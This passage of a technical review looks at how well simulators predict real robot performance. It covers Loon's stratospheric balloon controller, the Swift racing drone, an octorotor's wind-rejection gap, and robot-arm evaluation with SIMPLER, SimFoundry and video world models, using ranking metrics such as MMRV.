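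*EmbodiedSplat* also includes a sharper test of whether a policy's score in the scan it was trained in predicts its performance on the robot. The researchers trained two policies from scratch, one in each model of the lounge, and both became nearly perfect in simulation. On the robot, the policy from the Polycam model succeeded in five runs out of ten and the one from the splatting model in one. Chhablani and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in lighting, sensor noise and inaccurate movement, and the difference between the two policies to the better visual detail of the Polycam model. The simulated scores predicted neither the failures nor the difference. Policies first trained in hundreds of other buildings had less opportunity to overfit to one scan, and their simulated scores were a better guide to performance on the robot.

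SRCC has become a standard measure, and researchers now apply it to more than policies. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), each point in the correlation is an object that a robot tries to operate both in simulation and in reality. Small samples remain a problem. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares ways of teaching robots from human demonstrations, has only four methods per task. Because rankings of four are unstable, it pools 16 combinations of method and task. But a task that is easy both in simulation and in reality will then raise the correlation, even if the simulation results don't distinguish between the methods.

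Work on scanned environments has meanwhile concentrated on training. *One Scan is Enough* (2026), for instance, turns a single scan of a building into training material for a robot that follows spoken or written directions. In *Towards Physically Executable 3D Gaussian for Embodied Navigation*, Miao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in such scans that recalls the sliding robot. Gaussian splatting produces photorealistic views but not an environment that behaves physically, and they propose a method for adding the physical behavior. A splat on its own records only how a wall looks, so a developer still has to decide what happens when the robot drives into it.

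## A balloon and a racing drone: simulating air that cannot be modelled exactly

Kadian and colleagues could scan their test room because its walls and boxes stayed in place between the scan and the robot's runs, but air moves. Aljalbout and colleagues class atmospheric turbulence as chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs have little in common. Even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular run, so the developer of a flying machine has to put something other than an exact copy of the air in the simulator.

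Two well-known projects used different substitutes for an exact model of the air. Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons, trained its policy in a wide variety of simulated winds, none of which had to match the wind on any real flight. A team from the University of Zurich and Intel recorded how real flights of its racing drone, Swift, differed from simulated ones and added the difference to the simulator.

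### Steering a balloon by changing its altitude

Loon's balloons floated in the stratosphere, at around 20 km, and could not propel themselves sideways. An electric pump could force air into the envelope, which made the balloon heavier so that it sank, and releasing the air made it rise again. Wind direction often varies with altitude, so a controller can steer by moving the balloon to an altitude where the wind is favourable. Pumping uses power but releasing air uses almost none, according to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, an open simulator for this task. A balloon that descends too often after dark can therefore drain its battery before sunrise.

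The task, called station-keeping, is to keep the balloon within 50 km of a ground station, measured horizontally. The score is the share of time the balloon spends within that range. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts the number of possible decision sequences at about 3⁹⁶⁰, which corresponds to three choices (rise, sink or stay) every three minutes for two days. The balloon measures the wind only where it is and where it has been, so the controller relies on weather forecasts for the wind elsewhere, and these are not always accurate.

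Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, had helped build its hand-designed controller, StationSeeker, which engineers had refined over many years. To train a replacement, Loon and Google's AI researchers ran tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. Loon's real balloons had flown about a million hours by the time the first learned controller flew.

### Wind that only has to be typical

Loon's own simulator was proprietary. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, announced Google's open simulator for the same task, released together with StationSeeker and Loon's learned policy, Perciatelli44. Its winds start from ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a weather model. A neural network trained on these data generates new wind fields that resemble the historical ones. The simulator then adds noise:

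W(x, y, l, t) = W₀(x, y, l, t) + b(x, y, l, t)

The horizontal position is given by x and y, the air pressure (which stands for altitude) by l, and the time by t. W₀ is the generated wind field, which serves as the forecast, b is the noise that represents the forecast's error, and W is the wind that moves the balloon. Because b makes the forecast inexact, training favours policies that also use the wind the balloon measures in flight over policies that rely on the forecast alone.

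The noise must have the right pattern as well as the right size. The simulator uses Simplex noise, which varies smoothly, so forecast errors are similar at neighbouring places and times. A constant error of 1 m/s would put the balloon 43 km off course after 12 hours, nearly the whole permitted radius. If the error instead took a new random direction every three minutes, most of it would cancel out and the balloon would typically end up about 3 km off. A simulator with this second kind of noise would make forecasts look far more useful than they are, even though the error at any one moment would be just as large.

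The simulated winds never occurred and never will, but this doesn't make the simulator unrepresentative. The quantity of interest is an average:

J(π) = E₍F,W₎ [ share of time that policy π keeps the balloon within 50 km ]

F is the forecast, W is the true wind, and the average is over pairs of the two. The simulated average equals the real one if such pairs occur as often in the simulator as in nature. Individual wind fields don't have to be correct as long as the mix of pairs is right. That includes how often the wind blows the same way at every altitude, so that the balloon can't steer, and how wrong the forecasts tend to be.

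### The flights over Peru and the Pacific

According to Candido, the learned controller improved dramatically on the existing one in simulation. In July 2019 Loon flew an early version over Peru, while StationSeeker steered a second balloon nearby. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout, though Candido notes that the result of a single comparison can be due to chance.

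In the next, larger test, the learned policy Perciatelli44 steered a group of balloons over the equatorial Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of just over three balloons in the air at a time. It kept its balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. Loon had chosen a place where StationSeeker already performed very well, so a weak baseline cannot explain the result. StationSeeker headed quickly for the centre of the circle, often flew past it and had to turn back, while Perciatelli44 moved more slowly and let the balloon drift anywhere inside the circle. Loon then began using Perciatelli44 in its normal operations.

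The flights therefore confirmed the simulator's ranking of the two controllers. Candido gives no percentages for either the simulated or the real comparison, so his account does not show whether the simulator also predicted time in range correctly.

A test of this length could have checked such a prediction only roughly. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran Perciatelli44 in the open simulator 10,000 times, for two simulated days each. The policy kept the balloon in range 31.8% of the time, with a 95% interval of ±0.6 points. That interval implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 31 points. Loon's 3,000 hours amount to about 62 two-day runs. If those had varied as much and been independent, their average would have had a 95% interval of about ±8 points, and narrowing it to ±1 point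 would have taken roughly 20 years of balloon flight. But the balloons shared one region and the same few weeks of weather, so the flights contained less independent information than 3,000 hours suggests.

The 31.8% is also not a prediction for the Pacific flights. It comes from a different simulator, and its runs start at random places within 10 degrees of the equator and on random dates over four years, whereas Loon flew at one favourable spot. Even a perfect simulator would give a figure different from the flights' result unless the tester restricted it to that place and season.

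### A planner that beats the learned policy in simulation

Loon ended in 2021, but researchers still use Perciatelli44 as a benchmark. Pasetsky and colleagues noticed that most earlier work had compared learned balloon controllers only with simple hand-written rules, so they built a planner as a stronger baseline. It plans commands for the next 12 hours by repeatedly adjusting them to bring the predicted path closer to the station. It carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan, then plans again from the balloon's new position. Over the same 10,000 runs, it kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, about 1.8 hours a day more than Perciatelli44.

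By default, the planner had the advantage of using the test simulator's own equations for the balloon, whereas Perciatelli44 had learned in Loon's simulator. This does not explain the whole difference, because the planner still won with cruder equations that held the balloon's temperature, volume and battery charge fixed. Its wind data mattered more. The planner did better with a single column of wind values, corrected using the balloon's own measurements, than with the uncorrected forecast for the whole region, even though the column ignored how the wind changes from place to place and hour to hour.

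The comparison took place entirely in simulation, and the planner's lead depends on the size of the noise. When Pasetsky and colleagues multiplied the noise b by increasing factors, the lead shrank, and Perciatelli44 matched the planner when the noise was about three times its usual size. The planner chooses its route as if its wind estimate were exact, so a large error can ruin the plan. Perciatelli44 caps extreme wind speeds before they enter its neural network, which may protect it from such errors. A tester can choose between the two without knowing tomorrow's wind, but needs to know how wrong the forecasts usually are.

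### Correcting a simulator with 50 seconds of flight

A balloon flies through different weather each time, whereas Swift, the drone that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, repeatedly flew the same 75-metre lap through seven square gates. The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, so the drone itself was the main source of disturbance in the air. A balloon can be several kilometres from its ideal path without consequence, but racing drones exceed 100 km/h, and one that is slightly off course may hit a gate.

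Swift's simulator modelled the drop in battery voltage under load and reproduced the motor commands of the onboard flight controller to within 1%. Kaufmann and colleagues considered the aerodynamic forces too difficult to derive from basic physics, so they fitted a formula to measurements from real flights on the same track. Two important discrepancies remained. The real drone did not accelerate exactly as the simulated one did, and its estimates of its own position and speed were inexact. Swift made these estimates from a camera and motion sensors, and at high speed the images blurred and the estimates drifted. Detecting the gates corrected some of this drift.

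To measure both discrepancies, the researchers first trained a policy in the uncorrected simulator and flew it on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's true position to the policy during these flights, while the drone recorded estimates from its onboard sensors. The perception residual was the error in the estimated position, velocity and orientation compared with the motion-capture data, and the dynamics residual was the difference between the real and simulated accelerations.

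The two residuals behaved differently. The dynamics residual was largely the same whenever the drone repeated a movement, so a lookup was enough to model it. Given the drone's current state and thrust command, k-nearest-neighbour regression finds the five most similar moments among the 800 to 1,000 recorded ones and averages their residuals. The result enters the simulator as one more force:

v̇ = g + (f_prop + f_aero + f_res) / m

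Here v̇ is the drone's acceleration, m is its mass and g is gravitational acceleration. f_prop is the force from the propellers, f_aero is the aerodynamic force calculated with the fitted formula, and f_res is the residual force.

The perception residual was largely random, so the researchers modelled it with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process describes the plausible error curves and how likely each one is. For each simulated flight, the simulator draws nine curves, one for each of the three components of position, velocity and orientation. The errors are consistent over time, as real drift is, so like the smooth noise in the balloon's wind, they do not cancel out from one moment to the next.

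Training then continued in the corrected simulator for 20 million steps, a fifth as many as in the first round. A retrained policy flies differently and may reach situations that the recordings do not cover, so Kaufmann and colleagues recorded the new policy in flight, fitted the residuals again and retrained once more. In simulation, the policies from the first and second corrections differed by only 9 cm in distance from the gate centres and 0.02 seconds in lap time, so one round of correction was enough for this track.

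### Comparisons in simulation and races against champions

Kaufmann and colleagues tested Swift's policy against three alternatives in simulation. The first was trained in an idealised simulator, and the second was trained with domain randomization of the physics and observations. The third was a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest route. With idealised physics and exact position data, all four completed the track, and the conventional controller flew the fastest lap. The researchers then made the aerodynamics realistic, made the position data noisy, or did both. In each of these three settings, only Swift completed a lap.

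The comparison favours Swift, because the noisy position data came from the same model it had trained with. The alternatives also had no access to real flight data, which Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely fair. They therefore repeated the noisy-position test after giving every alternative the same noise model. The alternatives then got further round the track, but Swift was still the only one that finished reliably. This is good evidence for using recorded errors instead of guessed ones, but weaker evidence against domain randomization in general, since the test used one choice of random ranges and others might have done better.

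The races were a more independent test. Swift won five of nine against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, a two-time winner of another international title; and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion. Each pilot had a week to practise on the track. Swift also set the fastest time for a three-lap race, 17.47 seconds against Vanover's 17.96. It won 15 of the 25 races overall, or 60%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 77%. This shows that Swift could compete with champions, but there were too few races to establish that it would usually beat them.

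The result supports using the corrected simulator for training, but winning on the track does not show whether the simulator would have predicted the crash rate accurately.

Swift's ten defeats show more clearly what the simulator lacked. Swift lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. It had no information about its opponent's position. Vanover said he could feel the turbulence Swift left when he flew close behind it, and recordings of a drone flying alone contain no turbulence from another drone. Swift had also not trained to recover after a crash, while the human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked.

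Swift was also limited by lighting, because its perception system assumes that the track looks as it did during training. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the system can fail if it doesn't. NEDO, a Japanese public research agency, says that Swift could not handle lighting that was too strong, for example. Guido de Croon, in a commentary summarised in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, adds wind and less clearly defined gates to the challenges that remained for racing in any environment. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training the gate detector and fitting the perception residual in more varied conditions. This would combine both remedies, but each new condition would need its own recordings.

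### An octorotor outdoors

*Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) measured the gap in a policy's performance between simulation and reality for an octorotor, a drone with eight propellers. Neither Loon's account nor the Swift races measured this gap. The octorotor weighed about 10 kg, and a conventional controller did most of the flying. Every half second, the policy could change the commanded horizontal velocity by up to 1 m/s in each direction to counteract the wind. The policy had trained in simulation with winds of random direction and strength, turbulence and noisy observations.

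The researchers flew five missions at Fort Devens in Massachusetts, four on an E-shaped route and one on a longer route with more complex turns, which they called "Bugatti". To estimate the wind, they had the drone hold its altitude without holding its position and measured how fast it drifted. They then repeated the routes in simulation with the same average wind and added turbulence. The main measure was the drone's distance from the straight line between two waypoints:

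d = ‖(p − w₀) × (w₁ − w₀)‖ / ‖w₁ − w₀‖

Here p is the drone's position, w₀ the previous waypoint and w₁ the next one. The training had assumed a safety corridor with a 2-metre radius around this line. The table's figures for the E route are averages over its flights.

| Measure | E route, simulated | E route, real | Bugatti route, simulated | Bugatti route, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean deviation | 0.49 m | 1.18 m | 0.54 m | 1.29 m |
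| Maximum deviation | 2.00 m | 4.62 m | 2.04 m | 4.99 m |
| Time outside 2 m | 0% | 15.9% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
| Time outside 5 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper describes the increase in deviation as around 100%, but by these figures the real drone strayed about 2.4 times as far as the simulated one. A developer who had seen only the simulated flights would have had good reason to approve the policy for a 2-metre corridor, but the real drone was outside that corridor for a sixth to a fifth of the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn of this false confidence. Coursey and colleagues argue that the policy may still perform well enough where a wider corridor is acceptable, since no flight left a 5-metre one. However, the largest deviation on the Bugatti route was 4.987 metres, only 1.3 cm short of that limit.

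To find the cause, Coursey and colleagues compared how often each measured quantity took each value in simulation and in reality. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the simulated and real distributions, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or about 0.69, for distributions that do not overlap. Position and velocity matched well on the E route. The drone's heading did not, because the simulated drone always faced the same way, while the real drone's autopilot turned it to face each new waypoint. The estimates of the wind's force also differed, probably because the drone made them relative to its own heading.

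A second method pointed to the same cause. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated flights to compress and reconstruct the measurements, then applied it to the real flights. It made its largest errors when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated drone. The errors were much smaller once the researchers left heading out of the data.

This is strong evidence that heading was the biggest difference between the two environments, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra deviation, because the researchers did not fly the real drone with a fixed heading. The real autopilot also used different low-level control software, which could have contributed. The wind was light, about 1 m/s on one of the E flights and 4 m/s on the Bugatti route, so the figures do not show how large the gap would be in the strong winds the controller was mainly designed for.

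Domain randomization had varied the direction and strength of the wind, but it had not included turning the drone at every waypoint. Gusts had sometimes pushed the simulated drone away from its usual heading, and Coursey and colleagues think this accidental variation may have helped the policy cope with the turns.

### How far each remedy reaches

Domain randomization does not train a policy to handle conditions that the chosen range never produces. The policy may still handle them well, as Perciatelli44 seems to have done when the wind noise was tripled, but a tester cannot count on that.

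Widening the range, the obvious response, can reduce performance. The top speed in a turn of radius r is v = √(a·r), where a is the largest sideways acceleration that the drone can produce. A policy that must turn safely even when a is 20% lower than expected, but cannot detect the drop, has to fly the turn about 11% slower every time. Flying a whole race 11% slower would add about two seconds to Swift's time, and its fastest race beat the best human time by only half a second. A balloon controller loses less performance when it has to handle a wide range of winds, because it measures the wind as it drifts and has hours to adjust.

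A fitted correction avoids this drawback by describing the actual conditions, but its accuracy falls with distance from the recorded data. The Gaussian processes in Swift's simulator assume that the errors in two situations have a correlation of exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between the situations in units of a fitted length scale. The correlation is 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three, so a recording contains almost no information about a situation three length scales away. In the usual set-up, the model then predicts an average error of zero with a wide spread, which at least indicates the lack of data. The nearest-neighbour lookup averages the five closest recordings however far away they are, so a simulator can apply a correction to a manoeuvre that the drone has never flown, with no indication that the correction is unreliable.

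Developers can check both limits once the machine is in use. A balloon operator can compare the forecast errors measured in flight with the noise used in the simulator. A drone team can log how far each new situation lies from the nearest recorded one. Neither check would have detected the octorotor's change of heading if the log had covered only the wind.

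## Robot arms tested in built and learned simulators

Most of the robot-arm policies that researchers have compared in simulation and reality learned by imitation rather than reinforcement. People steer a robot by remote control, and a neural network learns to output the actions they chose when the cameras showed similar scenes. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the marker, and put the marker in the cup", and output arm movements.

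Testing a policy trained on real demonstrations raises the same question of whether the simulator predicts reality, but the policy has had no opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors during training.

Unlike the balloon and the drones, robot arms also have to touch objects. A difference of a few millimetres, or friction that nobody has measured, may determine whether a gripper lifts a can or knocks it over.

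### SIMPLER: copying only what the policy needs

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two real robot set-ups, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. SIMPLER uses simulation only to test policies trained on real data, whereas most earlier work trained policies in simulation and tested them in reality. Li and colleagues compared simulated and real results over about 1,500 evaluation episodes.

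The researchers wanted a simulator just realistic enough to rank policies correctly. An exact replica would have needed artists to model every object and someone to measure each object's centre of mass and friction. The researchers instead concentrated on two differences between the simulator and reality.

The first was control. The same command has to move the simulated arm as it moves the real one, and copying the settings of the real controller didn't achieve this: when the simulated arm replayed a recorded demonstration, it missed the can it was supposed to grasp. The researchers therefore searched for better values of the joints' stiffness p and damping d by minimising a version of the offline replay error:

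L(p, d) = (1/T) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖ + (1/T) Σᵢ arcsin( ‖Rᵢ − Rᵢ′‖ / (2√2) )

xᵢ and Rᵢ are the recorded position and orientation of the gripper at step i, xᵢ′ and Rᵢ′ are the simulated ones, and T is the number of steps. The recordings came from public sets of demonstrations, so the search needed no additional time on a real robot. After the search, the simulated arm picked up the can.

The second difference was appearance. The researchers took a frame from a real video, erased the robot and the movable objects, and used the result as the background for the simulated robot and objects, as in green-screen filming. They then projected photographs of the real objects onto the simulated shapes and adjusted the robot arm's colours. The Google Robot's arm looks different as it moves through the light, so they ran each test with four versions of its colours and averaged the results.

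### Mean maximum rank violation

To judge the result, Li and colleagues used the Pearson correlation (the SRCC of the navigation studies) and a new measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Let Rᵢ be the real score of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated score. For each pair of policies,

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if [Sᵢ < Sⱼ] ≠ [Rᵢ < Rⱼ], and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Each square bracket contains a statement that is either true or false, so V is the difference in real-world performance between two policies when the simulator ranks them in the wrong order. MMRV takes the largest V for each of the N policies and averages these values.

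Suppose three policies score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 in reality and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1 in simulation. The simulator swaps the first two, which differ by 0.2 in reality, and ranks the third correctly. The policies' worst ranking errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the MMRV is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. The Pearson correlation between the real and simulated scores is 0.79.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so it is lower for a simulator that ranks every policy correctly but scores the good ones too close together. It is also unstable when the policies are about equally good in reality. Spearman's rank correlation solves only the first problem, since swapping two nearly equal policies can lower it as much as swapping a good one and a bad one. MMRV was designed to distinguish these two kinds of swap.

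MMRV has its own weakness because it cannot exceed the range of the real scores. If five policies all succeed in 80% to 85% of real runs, the MMRV is at most 0.05, even for a simulator that ranks them in reverse. Like the correlation, MMRV does not detect a general bias. A simulator that gave scores of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 to policies with real scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would have a perfect MMRV of 0.

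### What SIMPLER predicted

The table gives success rates for picking up an empty drink can with the Google Robot. Each policy had 75 real trials. RT-1, RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo are policies trained on large collections of robot demonstrations.

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 at 15% of its training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
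| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1 at the start of its training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The correlation is 0.976 and the MMRV is 0.031, which are both excellent, yet the simulator ranks the three best policies in reverse order. The simulator's ranking may not be wrong, because the real-world difference between the first and third policies is under 7 points, which chance could easily produce in 75 trials. For the four best policies alone, the correlation falls to 0.62. Much of the 0.976 therefore comes from the gap between four fairly good policies and two poor ones, one of which had barely begun to learn. The simulator would have been little help to a developer choosing among the best policies.

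Over three groups of tasks with the Google Robot (picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers), Li and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.924 and an average MMRV of 0.056. They also tried two alternatives. Varying the lighting, backgrounds and textures heavily and averaging the results, as in domain randomization, gave a correlation of 0.778 and an MMRV of 0.143. Measuring how far each policy's actions differed from the demonstrator's on recorded images, without a simulator, did much worse (0.308 and 0.375). This may be because a policy tested on recorded images never has to act on the consequences of its own mistakes.

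The researchers also removed or disturbed parts of the simulator to see which mattered. Two less accurate settings of the arm's stiffness and damping worsened the MMRV on the can task from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100. Making only part of the scene look real did not help. In a test with three policies on the drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 both with no visual matching and with only a real background. It worsened to 0.142 when the researchers matched the drawers but not the robot, and improved to 0.050 when they matched everything. They suspect that a scene with mismatched parts disrupts a policy more than a fully artificial scene does, though three policies are too few to confirm this.

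Exact physics mattered less. The researchers varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction from 0.25 to 2.0. Success rates changed by up to 15%, but the MMRV stayed at 0.031 for every combination. SIMPLER mostly uses rigid objects, so this finding may not extend to cloth, cables or food.

### Three simulators compared on the same tasks

SIMPLER's correlation was much lower when other researchers measured it on different tasks. Their paper, *A Practical Recipe*, tested five more recent VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 real runs and 11,800 simulated runs in SIMPLER and two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers varied the appearance of the scene, the layout of the objects, and the wording of the instruction, and they also replaced the object with one the policy had not seen.

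| Simulator | Average correlation | Average MMRV | Best real policy ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 | in 3 of 4 kinds of change |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 | in 3 of 4 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 | in 2 of 3 |

SIMPLER's 0.402 is consistent with its earlier 0.924. Li and colleagues had built each simulated scene to match one real set-up, but the 2026 real-world trials used a different one, the DROID platform with a single Franka arm. The five policies tested in 2026 were all serious candidates, with no barely trained policy to widen the range of performance. SIMPLER also did not cover unseen objects or two of the nine tasks.

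The last column, counted from the published rankings, suggests that the simulators differ less when the goal is to choose which policy to use. With five policies, a correlation of 0.785 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.98 by Fisher's method, so the order of REALM and VLA-Arena could easily be due to chance. *A Practical Recipe* also warns against reading its results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

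Its more useful finding is that a simulator can misidentify which changes harm a policy most. For each policy, the researchers rescaled the harm done by each kind of change from 0 (least) to 1 (most). In reality, unseen objects did the most harm (1.00), followed by new layouts (0.68), new wording (0.24) and new appearance (0.01). REALM reproduced this order, with 1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0. In VLA-Arena, new layouts did the most harm (1.00), while unseen objects did little (0.30). A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would probably have worked on layouts when the robot's main difficulty was unfamiliar objects. Simulators that reproduced failures more realistically also ranked policies better, but this finding is based on only three simulators.

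A policy trained only on real images may fail in simulation because the simulated images look different, even if it could otherwise do the task. Training the policies on a few demonstrations collected in REALM improved the agreement between simulated and real results, raising the average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and halving the MMRV to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with none. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which the policies learned the simulated tasks so thoroughly that a change of wording, for instance, affected them less than it should have. Extra training also changes the policy's weights, so the policy tested in simulation is no longer the one that drives the robot, unless the developer deploys the retrained version.

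### Simulators built from a video

Building scenes by hand limits how many tasks a simulator can cover. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. It takes one video of a tabletop and estimates the distance to each point in the scene. It then separates the objects, generates a three-dimensional shape for each, and places the shapes where the real objects stood. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) estimates each object's mass and friction. The process takes about five minutes per object.

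The researchers compared simulated and real success on seven tasks, testing five policies on four of the tasks and three policies on the other three. They ran each policy 25 times per task in the real world, for a total of 725 real runs. The correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.911, and the MMRV averaged 0.018.

The simulator predicted real success rates much better for some tasks than for others, which these averages don't show. For putting a marker in a cup, every simulated rate was within 8 percentage points of the real one. For stacking dishes, two policies that succeeded in every real run succeeded in only 34% and 64% of simulated runs, and a third policy fell from 40% in real runs to 0% in simulation. The correlation for that task was still 0.883.

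The policies for stacking dishes and the two other hard tasks had received extra training on 50 real demonstrations of each task, which may have tuned them to how the real scene looked. Task length alone does not explain the shortfall, because on another long task, clearing five objects from a table, policies without extra training did about as well in simulation as in reality, or better.

For the task of throwing away a cup, the correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.910, but it depended on a single simulated success. The three policies succeeded in 20%, 48% and 0% of real runs and in 0%, 4% and 0% of simulated ones. With 25 runs per policy, 4% is one success. If the first policy had achieved that success instead of the second, the correlation would have been about −0.10.

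Ranawaka and colleagues raised the average correlation on the three hard tasks from 0.902 to 0.951 by starting the simulated runs partway through, for example with the drawer already open. This is a reasonable way to separate policies that would otherwise all score near zero, but the simulated task is then easier than the real one, so the simulated percentage cannot be used to forecast the real one.

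They also tested the same policies in PolaRiS, the simulator that uses Gaussian splatting, and obtained much lower correlations, including −0.396 for putting a cup in a bowl. They gave the policies no extra training in either simulator, although a small amount improves agreement in PolaRiS. Their result shows that SimFoundry needs less preparation, but not how the two compare when developers use PolaRiS as intended.

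### Policies trained inside the simulator

*SimFoundry* also reports results for policies trained on data from the simulator used to test them. The researchers trained versions of π0.5, a widely used VLA, on real demonstrations, simulated ones, or both, and tested every version in simulation and in the real world.

| Training data | Storing a marker, simulated | Storing a marker, real | Throwing away a cup, simulated | Throwing away a cup, real |
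|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
| Simulated | 60% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| Both | 60% | 92% | 60% | 96% |

The simulator underrates the version trained on real data and overrates the one trained on simulated data, so it ranks them in the wrong order on both tasks. The same happened with π0, an earlier model, on storing a marker. The correlation for that task is 0.31 across all six versions (three of each model), compared with 0.915 for the three policies trained on real data.

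Each version probably did better where the images and the arm's responses were familiar. Unlike the navigation policies in Habitat, these policies learned from demonstrations and so did not find simulator errors through trial and error, but the effect on the test was similar. In a separate experiment with a two-armed robot, a policy trained only in simulation threw away the cup in 97% of simulated runs and in none of the real ones.

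An SRCC or MMRV measured on policies trained on real data therefore cannot be applied to policies trained in the simulator. Comparing the two kinds of policy requires paired trials that include both.

### Using a world model as a simulator

A world model does without shapes, masses and friction coefficients. It is a video generator that has learned from recordings what a robot's cameras show after each movement. A test with one proceeds as follows:

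1. The tester supplies a first image, usually a photograph of a real scene from each of the robot's cameras, and an instruction.
2. The policy receives the image and the instruction and outputs an action.
3. The world model receives the images so far and the action, and generates the next image.
4. The policy receives the generated image as if it had come from the cameras, and outputs its next action. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until time runs out.
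5. A judge, either a person or another model, watches the finished video and scores it.

This loop does not compute forces or check for collisions, so if a cup in the video falls when the gripper opens, it is because cups fell in the recordings. The advantage is that a tester can start with a photograph of any scene without modeling the objects in it. Developers of self-driving cars use world models for similar reasons.

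In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, with a large set of robot recordings. The robot has two arms and four cameras, and the model generates all four views together as one tiled picture so that objects move consistently across them. The team tested eight versions of a VLA on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in other languages. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people scored it as a success or a failure. The simulated scores were lower than the real ones, but they correlated strongly with them and ranked the versions accurately.

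The team then used an image-editing model to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the first images, creating situations that the policies had not met in training. To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the same scenes with real items. For the strongest policy, the world model correctly predicted that extra toys would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and a new object to handle the most (correlation 0.86, MMRV 0.06). The world model was less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because every policy did badly. In all, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

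In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report an even higher correlation, 0.989 across eight policies. They took the first images of episodes from RoboArena, a public benchmark that runs policies on real DROID robots, and had the same policies act from those images inside their world model. A language model scored the resulting 4,186 videos, each 30 seconds long. The researchers then compared the policies' average scores with RoboArena's published ranking instead of running real trials themselves. The whole evaluation took about 100 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

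A correlation of 0.989 with eight policies has a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 1.00 by Fisher's method, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is also stronger than most because the world model had learned from the DROID recordings and not from the RoboArena scenes. However, it concerns averages over hundreds of runs per policy, and Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation was lower with fewer runs. The comparison also does not establish that the same runs failed in the videos and on the robot.

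### Errors that grow during a run

A world model receives its own output as input, so a small mistake in one image affects all the later ones. A cup that blurs slightly may become a bowl or vanish a second later.

The standard remedy has a side effect that matters for testing. Jeon and colleagues compared several ways of training a world model. A model trained only on real images never learns to recover from its own mistakes, and its long videos deteriorate. Training it on images it generated itself keeps the videos plausible, but the model follows the robot's actions less faithfully because the generated images don't always match the recordings used as training targets. Suppose a recording shows a gripper closing on a cup, but in the generated image the cup has drifted two centimetres to the left. The target for the next image still shows the cup in the gripper. A model that learns from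 many such examples may put the cup into the gripper even when the policy has missed it.

Their own method, Step Forcing, lets the model take only one step of its own before correcting it, and mixes in some real images to keep actions tied to their effects. In a small test with a robot pushing objects, it produced the most accurate images of the five methods, both within the length of video used in training and beyond it, though all five deteriorated past that length.

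For the main experiment, the model was trained on clips of 45 frames, or three seconds at its 15 frames per second, and then had to generate 30 seconds of video. It directly uses at most the previous 77 frames, about five seconds, so it may lose track of an object that a closed drawer or the robot's arm hides for longer.

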